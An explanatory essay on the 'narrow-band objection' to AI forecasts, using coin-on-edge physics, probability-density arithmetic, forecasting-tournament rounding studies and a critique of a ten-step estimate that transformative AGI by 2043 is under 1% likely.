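# Can the odds of an AI reaching one exact level of capability be estimated? Narrow forecasts and the coin that lands on its edge

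## What the comparison with a coin on its edge claims

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes predict a very specific outcome, such as AI reaching a stated level of ability in a stated year, or becoming able to do one thing while it remains unable to do the next. Critics reply that AI could easily fall short of the level or go well past it, so ending up exactly there would be like a tossed coin landing on its edge. The general form of this reply is the narrow-band objection, which holds that an outcome is unlikely because AI's capability, or the date on which AI attains it, has to fall inside a small range. The coin image has no documented origin in writing about AI, so it is treated here as a form of argument rather than the position of a particular critic.

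A car journey shows why the argument is appealing and how it can go wrong. A friend drives for five hours and spends ten minutes of that time in a small town. Someone who bets at a random moment that she is in the town has about a one in thirty chance of winning, even though she is certain to drive through it. The chance is much higher if she likes to have lunch there, or if the bridge on the far side is down, because she then spends longer in the town.

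### Dates, levels and bands

A point estimate is a single value for an unknown quantity, such as "2034" for the arrival of some kind of AI, without the spread of other possible values. A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each possible value, and its median is the value with half the probability on either side. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is therefore 2034, but in the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in about 2031. A journalist who wanted one year from him could print either, but readers would not learn that he gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045.

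Probability density is probability per unit of the quantity, in this case per year, so multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval gives the interval's probability. By Alexander's figures, there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives in the seven years between 2027 and 2034, or about 3.6 percentage points a year, and another 25% chance that it arrives in the eleven years to 2045, or about 2.3 points a year. If the probability spreads evenly between his dates, the chance that AGI arrives in any one year around 2030 is about 3.6%. The year of his favourite scenario is presumably a little more likely than the years around it, but he can consistently call it the most likely year and still expect AGI to arrive in a different one.

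A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system can do some stated thing that it could not do below it. A capability band is the range between two thresholds, where a system can do the first thing but not the second. AI that can do most office work but cannot outdo the best experts sits in such a band. Alexander's lower threshold is AGI, as he defines it. His upper threshold is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different systems may excel in different fields. He gives a 25% chance that less than a year separates the two, a 50% chance that less than four years do, and a 75% chance that less than ten do. These figures are one writer's judgement rather than measurements, but unlike most published opinions, they are complete enough to calculate with.

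### Passing through, being there, stopping

Three claims about the office-work band are easy to confuse: that AI will pass through it at some time, that AI will be in it on a given date, and that AI will stop in it. Their probabilities differ widely.

If AI eventually surpasses the best experts, it will almost certainly pass through the band on the way. It could miss the band only by jumping over it, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) doubt that progress takes jumps of that size. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability makes no large, discontinuous leaps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They add that progress could still be fast, because AI that automates research could accelerate it. On their assumptions, AI could therefore cross the band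 without fail but leave it within months. Developers also release their models one at a time, so a small enough band might fall between two releases, and the public would never see an AI that was in it.

AI is in the band on a given date if it has crossed the lower threshold but not the upper one. Alexander gives no probability for this, but his other figures imply one. If the probability is again spread evenly between the dates and durations he names, and the time AI spends in the band does not depend on when it enters, the chance that AI is in the band in 2034, his median year, is roughly 23%. About 9 percentage points come from the case where AI crossed the lower threshold by 2027 and took seven years or more to reach the upper one. About 14 or 15 come from the case where it crossed the lower threshold between 2027 and 2034 and had not yet left the band. By the same calculation, the chance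 for 2030 is about 21%.

The second supposition is doubtful on Alexander's own account. He lists AI's improvement of itself among the reasons for both an early AGI and a short stay in the band, while shortages of computing power would both delay AGI and lengthen the stay. AI that reached the band early would therefore tend to leave it quickly. Only the earlier half of his arrival dates can put AI in the band in 2034, so the correct figure is probably somewhat below 23%. That is still much more likely than a coin landing on its edge. The best AI is unlikely to be in his band on any particular date, but his median estimate has it staying there for several years, and a period that long is more likely to include a given date than a single year is.

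Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will stay in the office-work band for more than ten years once it reaches the lower threshold. That 25% includes both a permanent halt and every case in which AI takes fifteen or thirty years to move beyond the band. So a person can consistently believe that AI will almost surely pass through the band, that it has perhaps one chance in five of being there in a chosen year, and that it has a smaller chance of staying for good.

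Much of the trouble in arguments about AI comes from answering one of these claims with the odds of another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, is sceptical of rapid change and describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but still resembles earlier technologies in its effects. The essay says that it is not claiming progress will stop at that point, and that what comes after is unknown. Objecting that AI is unlikely to stop at so manageable a level therefore does not refute it. A critic would have to argue that the period it describes will be too short to plan for, or will never look as the essay describes, and either argument needs evidence about speed and effects.

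Even if AI must pass through a stage when it is useful and still controllable, it doesn't follow that the stage will last long. This matters to anyone hoping for a warning before AI is too strong to stop, because a warning helps only if there is time to act on it.

### Against exact dates, and against a convenient halt

People who agree on little else raise this objection. Sceptics of forecasts that name a year use it to dispute the date, while people who fear very powerful AI use it to argue against the hope that progress will halt at a level that suits us. The first group applies it to a narrow range of time and the second to a narrow range of capability, which is one reason the two uses are rarely discussed together.

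Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative who is himself worried about AI, states the case against exact dates well. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says a common error is to adopt a point estimate and ignore its error bars. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from about three years to more than a hundred. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of science and technology. Quoting only "2038" would badly misrepresent him, and he thinks "we don't know" is a better summary than any year.

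The published record partly supports him. Shah and colleagues review forecasts made between 1970 and 2024, which range from the statistician I. J. Good's estimate of 1993, give or take ten years, to a 2016 survey in which AI researchers put the even-odds date at 2061. Part of the spread exists because the forecasters had different levels of AI in mind, but Shah and colleagues still conclude that forecasters should be wary of placing much probability on any one trajectory.

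None of this makes a late date more likely. The probability of 2027 may be small, but it is at least as large as the probability of 2047, and usually larger. Ord warns ministers against taking "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date is convenient, and compares them to the authorities of a town near a volcano whose experts disagree. If some expect an eruption within a year and others in ten, the town needs an evacuation plan now and earthworks for later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity, also refuse to name a date. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they recall the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready for testing in six years.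 They also note that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked a year later, and in 2033 a year after that.

The objection has much less force against a range. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A nine-year span is too wide to reject for being narrow, so a critic has to dispute the reasons for it. A critic might still think the estimate too early, or object that "could" attaches no probability to it.

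Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, uses the objection in the opposite way in *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026). He distinguishes people who expect AI to do most digital work while daily life stays recognisable from people who expect AI to do nearly everything better than humans. Moving from the first view to the second, he writes, means "realizing that intelligence does not stop anywhere near the human level". In that piece he asserts this more than he argues for it. Shah and colleagues reach a similar view more cautiously. They looked for principled arguments that AI will stop improving once it matches the most capable humans and found none, but they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

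Some people go further and argue that AI will probably cross the human range very quickly. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes and rejects their reasoning, which is that the brains of the slowest and sharpest humans are almost identical, so human-level ability must be a very narrow band within all possible intelligence. The weak step is the one from design to time, because a small difference between brains could still take engineers a long time to reproduce. Alexander expects AI to pass the best humans, but his median estimate for the last part of the climb is four years.

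The closest recorded argument to the coin image comes from *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between two AI researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Demski said it would seem "an odd coincidence" if progress stopped right around human level. He pointed to language models, whose writing had gone from roughly elementary-school level in 2018 to roughly graduate-school level in 2024, and saw no reason for the improvement to end there. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn mostly from text that humans wrote, so their progress might well stall within the human range, in which case stopping there would be no coincidence. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had first put it. He relied instead on newer training methods, in which developers reward a model for correct answers and no longer depend only on its imitation of human writing.

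## What makes a narrow outcome likely or unlikely

In 1993 the physicists Murray and Teare estimated that a US nickel lands on its edge about once in 6,000 tosses. They dropped brass nuts of different proportions, rather than nickels, onto a flat surface with random starting conditions and measured how often each came to rest in its less stable position. A computer simulation of the falls agreed well with the experiment, and they extended it to an object as thin as a nickel.

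*Teaching Bayesian Model Comparision with the Three-Sided Coin* (Kuindersma and Blais, 2007) describes the simulation. The coin turns at a steady rate as it falls, and when a corner hits the floor, the impact changes both its vertical speed and its spin. One parameter sets how strongly it bounces, from 0 (it stops dead) to 1 (it loses no energy). The estimate therefore depends on the floor as well as the coin, and is best treated as approximate. Kuindersma and Blais's table lists 17 edge landings in 10,000 for a nickel, ten times the original figure quoted beneath it. A misplaced decimal point may explain the difference, since 17 in 100,000 would match.

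A coin would land on its edge far more often if its shape alone decided the outcome. A nickel is 21.21 mm across and 1.95 mm thick, according to the U.S. Mint's *Coin Specifications*. If it turned end over end and did not bounce, it would tip towards whichever surface its weight favoured when it touched the ground. Kuindersma and Blais calculate that it would then land on its edge 5.8% of the time, about 350 times as often as Murray and Teare estimate for the same coin.

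Bouncing accounts for the gap, because a weak bounce is enough to knock a nickel off its edge, but it takes a strong one to stand it up from lying flat. By the Mint's dimensions, the nickel's centre has to rise only about 0.045 mm for the coin to tip over its rim and fall, but about 9.7 mm for a flat coin to stand up.

Kuindersma and Blais build a simple model on this difference. Once the coin has too little energy to rise off a face, a single fall towards a face ends the toss. To finish on its edge, it has to fall towards the edge at every bounce until it has too little energy to leave the edge either. If each fall has a 5.8% chance of going that way, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 5,000, and of four in a row about 1 in 86,000. The model is too crude to give the odds for a nickel, because the number of bounces depends on how much energy each one absorbs. But it explains how a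 6% chance can shrink to one in thousands while the edge stays the same width.

### How thick a coin would need to be

A classic puzzle is to work out how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, repeat the story that the mathematician John von Neumann immediately answered that the thickness should be about 0.354 of the diameter. They presume he pictured the coin inside a sphere.

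Take a coin of thickness h and diameter D, and enclose it in a sphere that touches both of its rims. The diameter of the sphere equals the diagonal of the coin, √(h² + D²). Now draw a line from the centre of the coin straight down towards the floor. If every orientation of the coin is equally likely, the line is equally likely to leave the sphere at any point on its surface. When it leaves through the belt between the two rims, the coin settles on its edge, and when it leaves through either of the caps, the coin settles on a face. The area of such a belt is proportional to its height, so the belt's share of the sphere is its height divided by the sphere's:

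P(edge) = h / √(h² + D²)

The formula h/√(h² + D²) gives the chance that a coin of thickness h and diameter D lands on its edge. For that chance to be one in three, 9h² must equal h² + D². Then D² = 8h², and h/D = 1/(2√2), or about 0.354. For a nickel, the formula gives about 9%.

The derivation assumes that the coin does not bounce. Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, suggest a pile of sand or the palm of a hand as surfaces where that would hold. The derivation also assumes that the coin can take up every orientation, but a real coin's angular momentum stays fixed in flight and restricts how it turns. A coin flipped end over end passes through a circle of orientations rather than a whole sphere. Its chance of landing on edge is then the share of that circle taken up by edge landings, and the thickness needed for a one-in-three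 chance rises to 1/√3 of the diameter, or about 0.577.

Bouncing again raises the thickness a coin needs to land on its edge one time in three. Gaek and Sukhov (2024), in *Investigating the probability of a cylindrical coin landing on its side*, built a robot to throw 3D-printed coins and compared the results with a model that includes the bounces. They estimated that thickness at about 0.75 of the diameter for coins that turned end over end. For coins that tumbled in every direction, they used hand throws and computer simulations and estimated about 0.4. Subramanian (2021), in *Thickness of a three-sided coin*, simulated more than 700 million tosses and estimated slightly less than 0.866.

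The answer ranges from about a third of the diameter to nearly nine-tenths, depending on how the coin moves and what it lands on. Mahadevan and Yong connect this to Bertrand's paradox, which shows that a probability is ill defined until someone specifies the process that produces the outcome. A critic who calls an outcome a thin slice describes only its width, which isn't enough to determine its probability.

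The process can also favour the middle outcome. In *A statistical mechanical analysis on the possibility of achieving fair cylindrical dice*, Brustelo, Vivaldi and Marques (2023) point out that a stick is a cylinder, and nobody expects a thrown stick to come to rest on its end. If a cylinder is longer than it is wide, tipping it off its side takes more energy than tipping it off its end, and bouncing tends to move it onto its side.

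### From a resting coin to a moving one

A nickel turning end over end points its edge at the ground twice per turn and spends about 5.8% of its flight in positions from which it would settle on its edge. Landing in sand captures the coin's position at a random moment of the flight, while landing on a hard floor shows where it comes to rest. The proverbial odds of a coin landing on its edge are odds of coming to rest there, so they bear on the claim that AI will stop in a narrow band of capability, not on the claim that it will be in that band on a certain date.

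Any exact point on a continuous scale, such as time, has probability zero. The chance that AI crosses some threshold at exactly noon on 1 March 2031 is zero, and so is the chance for every other instant, yet if AI ever crosses the threshold, it will do so at some instant. An interval has a positive probability, but halving its length roughly halves that probability, and the same is true of every rival interval. A tiny probability is therefore no evidence against a forecast when every alternative of the same size also has a tiny probability. It does matter when a plan or prediction succeeds only if the crossing falls in one particular interval.

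A capability band can be treated in the same way if its width is measured in time, which also avoids the problem that capability has no agreed unit. Let L be the date when AI crosses the lower threshold and U the date when it crosses the upper one. If AI does not lose abilities once it has them, then for any date t

P(in the band at t) = P(L ≤ t) − P(U ≤ t)

If someone gives AI a 60% chance of crossing the lower threshold by 2032 and a 45% chance of crossing the upper one by then, they must give it a 15% chance of being in between.

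There is a shortcut for short stays. If AI stays in the band for exactly one year, it is there on date t only if it arrived during the year before t. The chance of that is the arrival density around t, multiplied by one year. When the length of the stay is uncertain, the average length takes its place:

P(in the band at t) ≈ (arrival density at t) × (expected time in the band)

Suppose AI is certain to reach the lower threshold within the next ten years and is equally likely to do so at any time in that period. The density is then 10 percentage points a year. If AI stays in the band for a year, the chance of finding it there on a given date in the middle of the decade is 10%. If it stays for a month, the chance is about 0.8%, which is still about fifty times the chance of the nickel landing on its edge.

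The odds depend heavily on how the forecast is worded. A one-month stay in the band has a 0.8% chance of including a particular date but about an 11% chance of overlapping a particular calendar year, because AI could enter the band at any time in that year or in the month before it. Using the odds for a single day in 2031 to judge the forecast "AI will be in the band during 2031" understates its chance by a factor of thirteen.

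Because the formula uses the average stay, an unlikely long stay can matter more than a likely short one. With the same even ten-year spread, if AI has an 80% chance of passing through the band in a month and a 20% chance of taking three years, the average stay is eight months. The chance that AI is in the band on a given date late in the decade is then about 6.7%, and six of those percentage points come from the three-year case. If AI is found in the band on that date, the odds are about nine to one that it is having a long stay, even though a short one was much more likely at the outset.

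The shortcut assumes that the arrival density is fairly level over the length of a stay, and that early arrivals do not tend to bring shorter stays than late ones. It fails when the stay is long compared with the uncertainty about arrival. If AI is sure to arrive within ten years and to stay for twenty, it will certainly be in the band in year fifteen, but the shortcut gives a probability of zero because the density of arrivals in that year is zero. Subtracting the two probabilities still gives the right answer. Scott Alexander's estimates need that exact method because they allow for very long stays.

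### What even odds on six months would require

Some forecasts place an event, rather than a stay at one level of capability, within a window of a few months. We can work out how confident the forecaster has to be from the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre, and half lies within 0.674 standard deviations.

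A six-month window centred on the most likely date extends three months to either side. For a normal distribution to put half its probability in that window, three months must equal 0.674 standard deviations, so the standard deviation must be about 4.4 months. Forecasters who give even odds to that window therefore also imply a 95% chance that the event will happen within about nine months of its centre. With a standard deviation of one year, the best six-month window holds only about 20% of the probability.

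| Standard deviation | Chance that the event falls in the best six-month window | Length of the central 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 1 year |
| 4.4 months | 50% | 1 year 5 months |
| 1 year | 20% | 3 years 11 months |
| 2 years | 10% | 7 years 10 months |
| 5 years | 4% | 19 years 7 months |

These are the chances for a window centred on the most likely date, and a window of the same length centred on any other date has a lower chance. With a standard deviation of one year, a six-month window centred a year away from the most likely date has about a 12% chance of containing the actual date.

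Published forecasts of powerful AI are usually much more spread out than those in the upper rows of the table. Alexander's figures put the chance of AGI arriving in a given half-year around 2030 at less than 2%, and Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI is roughly a century long. Neither could give even odds to any six-month window without abandoning most of what he believes about the other windows.

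The figure of 4.4 months depends on the bell shape. A forecaster could reasonably put half the probability on one half-year and scatter the rest over decades, but would have to name a specific reason to expect the event in that half-year. A developer might have finished a system, measured its abilities and announced a release date. The event then happens on time unless the release falls through, in which case nobody knows how long the delay will be.

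### When a narrow-looking outcome is likely

The chance of finding AI within a band of capability depends partly on how fast AI crosses the band. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every four months, and that the upper threshold is eight times the lower one. AI then needs three doublings to cross the band, which take a year. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes half as long as the one before, AI crosses in seven months. If each later one takes twice as long, it needs 28 months. Suppose also that AI is equally likely to reach the lower threshold at any time in a ten-year period. The chance of finding it in the band on a given date late in that period is then 10% at the steady pace, about 6% if progress speeds up and about 23% if it slows down. A critic who says the band is too narrow to be likely therefore needs an argument about speed as well as about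 the distance between the thresholds.

Good evidence about the date can make even a short window likely. A coin toss is predictable in the same sense. *Randomness of the tossed coin* (Kapitaniak, 2012) explains that someone who knows the coin's starting speed and spin precisely enough can predict how it will land, unless the starting conditions are too near the boundary between two outcomes. Each further bounce makes those boundaries more intricate, so prediction requires more precise knowledge, but only in the limit of infinitely many bounces would no amount of precision be enough. Likewise, fewer surprises can upset a forecast about AI for next spring than one for 2035. The evidence must still narrow the spread of plausible dates to about the size of the window, and for even odds on a six-month window that means an error of a few months.

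The odds of a free toss may not apply if a force holds the outcome in place. Brustelo and colleagues note that anyone with some care and patience can balance a coin on its edge, and the figure of 1 in 6,000 is irrelevant to a coin placed that way. If something held AI within a band, AI would stay there longer and the probability of finding it there would rise. Anyone who relies on such a force has to say what it is and how long it will last. AI could also leave the band sooner if it speeds up the research that carries it over the upper threshold. Its position would then be more like that of the bouncing nickel, which needs very little energy to leave its edge.

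## Whether the odds can be given as one number

"There is a 17% chance of AGI by the end of 2028" gives an exact probability but only a vague date. It leaves an 83% chance that AGI arrives later or never, and it favours no particular month before the deadline. "AGI will probably arrive in the spring of 2028" is a much stronger claim, even without a percentage, because it puts over half the probability within three months. The narrow-band objection applies to this second forecast. A critic of the first would instead object that nobody knows enough about AI to say 17% rather than 12% or 25%.

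If that complaint is right, it also weakens the objection. A critic who thinks AI is unlikely to be within some band of capability on some date is making an estimate too. Multiplying probability density by the width of the band gives that estimate only if the critic already has a density.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. But they wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story and then tests whether numerical forecasts contain information that such phrases lose.

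Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

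They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again. Scales with two, three and seven bins correspond roughly to phrases such as "we judge that", to low, moderate and high confidence, and to a vocabulary that runs from "remote" to "almost certain", respectively. The table gives the average increase in error. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

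| Number of bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original error was so small. If one of them gives 95% to an event that happens, rounding the forecast to 83.3%, the middle of the top third, multiplies the error by eleven. Their median losses were smaller but still substantial, at 142% for two bins and 10% for seven.

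None of this shows that anyone can tell 17% from 18%. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the number of bins beyond which rounding caused no detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about eleven, each about nine percentage points wide. Their test was deliberately conservative, so the best forecasters may be able to make somewhat finer distinctions. But about three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five points. A forecast of 17% is easier to defend as meaning "more than 10% and less than 25%" than as a claim about the last digit.

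A single number is harder to justify when the probability is very small, as it tends to be in the narrow-band objection. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of the range. This slightly reduced ordinary forecasters' median error but raised their average error, and it made superforecasters' forecasts less accurate. So a very low number may be informative if the forecaster has an excellent record, but an ordinary forecaster's choice between 2% and 7% deserves less trust.

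The study's main limit as a guide to AI forecasts is that it tested short-term predictions, made on average 76 days before the question closed. Rounding made forecasts less accurate at every time range in the data, but the tournament could not test forecasts many years ahead. Its participants also found out fairly soon whether they had been right, and could learn from it. The tournament therefore gives good reason to express forecasts about the arrival of AGI in numbers, but only weak reason to believe any particular number, because no one has a record of resolved forecasts on that question.

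### When the evidence supports only a range

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, have doubted whether a unique event can have a probability. Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know", and Toby Ord would like forecasters to say almost the same about AI. Forecasters in the tournament routinely forecast unique events, so uniqueness alone is a weak reason to refuse to give a number, and thin evidence is a better one.

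You might give a 50% chance of heads to a coin that has come up heads in half of a thousand tosses, and a 50% chance of landing with a chosen side up to a bent scrap of metal that nobody has ever thrown, but only the coin's figure is based on evidence. The theory of imprecise probability records this difference by representing a person's opinion as a set of probability distributions, containing every distribution that the evidence leaves reasonable. The lowest and highest probabilities of an event across the set are called its lower and upper probabilities. They would be close together for the coin and far apart for the scrap of metal. For AGI by 2028, they might be 5% and 30%.

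The two figures can be read as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2028. The lower probability is the most you would pay for the ticket, here 5 cents, and the upper probability is the least you would accept for selling one, here 30 cents. Between those prices you would neither buy nor sell. A person with a single probability of 17% would buy at 16 cents and sell at 18. Defenders of ranges think the evidence is too poor to justify trading so readily. Their opponents can reply that the ends of the range are exact numbers too, and that nothing in the evidence favours 5% over 4%.

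A range can be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a precaution that would save $10 billion if AGI arrives by 2028 and nothing otherwise. If it cares only about expected cost, it should spend the money when the probability exceeds 10%. A range of 5% to 30% includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold, but the government still has to choose, because not spending is also a choice. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can coherently support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify the cost.

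That argument proves slightly less than it seems to, because the government could adopt a rule of guarding against the worst case in its range. It would then buy the precaution because it cannot rule out 30%. This rule lets the upper end of the range decide, but that weighting reflects caution rather than a belief that 30% is the right figure. It is reasonable to want both a single number, so that others can check the decision, and a range, to show how far new evidence might move that number.

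Friedman and colleagues also draw a distinction that explains why one number can be misleading for a date and harmless for a probability. A single year leaves out how uncertain the date is, as when someone reports only Ord's "2038". But if you think the chance of an event is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, you can treat it as 20% for a single bet, because you would win 20% of such bets in the long run.

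The shortcut stops working when several events depend on the same unknown. Suppose two events either both have a 10% chance or both have a 30% chance, with each case equally likely, and are otherwise independent. The chance that both happen is the average of 1% and 9%, which is 5%. Multiplying 20% by 20% gives only 4%. The error is small for two events, but for ten, multiplying gives a chance about 29 times too low.

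### How the answer depends on the way outcomes are divided

When evidence is scarce, you can list the possible outcomes and share the probability equally among them, but the answer depends on how you list them. Suppose you want the chance that a weighted twenty-sided die lands on a particular face, and you don't know how it is weighted. You would estimate 50% if you listed two outcomes, that the face comes up or that it doesn't, and 5% if you listed all twenty faces.

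The second answer is better because you have no more reason to expect one face of the die than another, so "this face" is less likely than "any of the other nineteen". Levels of AI capability have no natural equivalent to faces, so people can divide them as they please. A defender of some forecast might say that AI will be below the band, in it or above it, and claim a one in three chance. A critic might divide the same scale into a hundred levels and give the band 1%. Both figures depend only on how the scale was divided. Treating heads, tails and edge as equally likely would likewise give a nickel a one in three chance of landing on its edge, about two thousand times Murray and Teare's estimate.

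The same difficulty affects flat priors, which spread probability evenly over the values of an unknown quantity before there is any evidence. Suppose the economic value of AI that falls short of AGI will stop growing somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. The chance that it stops between $1 trillion and $10 trillion is 90% if you spread the probability evenly over dollars, but about 17% if you spread it evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Both priors are flat, so the difference comes only from the choice of scale.

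Two participants in an online debate about the speed of AI progress disagreed over a prior of this kind. One believed that AGI would probably arrive suddenly, before lesser AI had transformed the economy. The other thought that growing AI revenue should count against this belief, because if revenue from lesser AI was going to level off at some unknown value, each factor of ten it passed ruled out some of the possibilities. The first objected that this assigned a flat prior to a view that did not contain one. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and it would be absurd to treat this lack of a prediction as a forecast spread evenly over every scale from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe. A physicist would use other knowledge of nuclear physics to find the half-life. Similarly, a forecaster could estimate AI revenue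 by looking at what AI did and how large its markets were. Translation alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so hardly anyone should have expected AI revenue to level off below $1 billion, and passing that mark was little evidence of anything.

The tritium argument shows that a flat prior shouldn't be used automatically, but people who expect a sudden arrival still have to make a forecast. A sudden arrival requires that lesser AI has not already transformed the economy, so they must also expect AI's value to stay below some level until then. The other participant could fairly ask what that level was, and why $1 trillion was possible but $10 trillion wasn't. If their theory doesn't provide a probability distribution, they need to get one from somewhere else.

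In a related exchange, one forecaster gave 10% to 20% to an extreme version of sudden AI progress, and a critic thought such figures were overconfident. The forecaster replied that it would be hard to spread probability over many strange futures without giving about that little to several of them, including a future with no dramatic change. The arithmetic is sound, because five mutually exclusive scenarios cannot average more than 20% each. A person who gives a narrow scenario 10% may be confident only that there are many alternatives.

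### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, cheaply and on a large scale. Superhuman AI would not qualify if it was expensive, nor would cheap AI that was unreliable at some tasks. They divided the route to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

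| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks quickly enough | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a human's | 16% |
| Manufacturers produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% |
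| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The first five estimates multiply to about 1%, and the last five reduce that to 0.4%. Few of them look extreme on their own, but small changes to all ten can change the product a lot. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 70% give 2.8%, and ten at 80% give 10.7%. Someone who was a little too pessimistic at every step could easily get a result ten times too low.

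In the discussion that followed, a commenter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for this danger, the "multiple-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky argues that a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that do happen. Another commenter thought it premature to call this a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had based it on two examples. One was the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination, which turned out to be wrong, and the other concerned cryonics, where nobody yet knows the answer. Businesses successfully estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, but they have measured those rates on many earlier visitors, and AGI forecasters have no such measurements.

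Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A commenter objected that the steps were correlated, since cheap AI and large-scale chip production would probably go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the factors were "massively correlated" but said they had allowed for this. Without the earlier steps, they said, their figure for chips would have been far below 46%. The dispute is therefore about whether they raised the later figures enough.

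A simple model shows how much the chance of each step might need to rise as earlier steps succeed. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy, with each of ten steps having a 90% chance, or hard, with each having a 30% chance. The first step then has a 60% chance. But success is evidence that AI is easy, so the second step has a 75% chance given the first, the third has an 84% chance given the first two, and later steps approach 90%. The chance of completing all ten is about 17%. A forecaster who used 60% for every step would get 0.6%, nearly thirty times too low.

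High conditional probabilities feel immodest, which may make them the hardest part of the method to get right. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one author replied that estimates above 60% for the first step were completely reasonable, but that they "struggle to justify anything near 100%", and attributed the small product of the estimates to uncertainty about the future. Yet that product implies 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043, and the same modesty can produce the opposite conclusion. For AGI to be absent after twenty years, it must fail to arrive in every one of them. A forecaster reluctant to put the chance of a year without AGI above 90% would multiply twenty such figures and conclude that AGI had an 88% chance of arriving.

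A strict list of steps can also leave out ways of compensating for a failure. In the same discussion, a critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five normally distributed quantities will exceed its average, and answering 1 in 32 because each of the five has to exceed its own. The correct answer is one in two, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Unusually efficient software might similarly make up for scarce chips. The reply was again that the probabilities were conditional, but this only partly answers the objection. Correct conditional probabilities give the chance that every item on the list happens, which is too low if AGI does not need every item. The critic did acknowledge that the paper allows for software more efficient than the brain when it estimates running costs.

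Outside events could help as well as hurt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted five kinds of disaster that might push AI off course, and a commenter proposed adding three kinds of good fortune that might put it back: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of being enough raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each 1% still raised it to around 3%. The commenter chose these figures to show how much the structure of the calculation matters, and admitted that good luck would have to be extraordinary if AI was otherwise decades behind schedule. The commenter also noted that the 30% risk from war depended on Taiwan's central place in chip production, which would matter less in a world that had already expanded production massively. One of the two forecasters conceded that, for this reason, the 30% might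 be too high.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the larger disagreement was over AI that automates research and development, which he expected to shorten the wait for AGI radically. Such AI would raise several of the later probabilities in the list at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a weaker effect. They argued that even if labour became free, researchers would still have to wait for computing power and experiments, and that if AI cheaply automated half of all work, the other half would remain a bottleneck.

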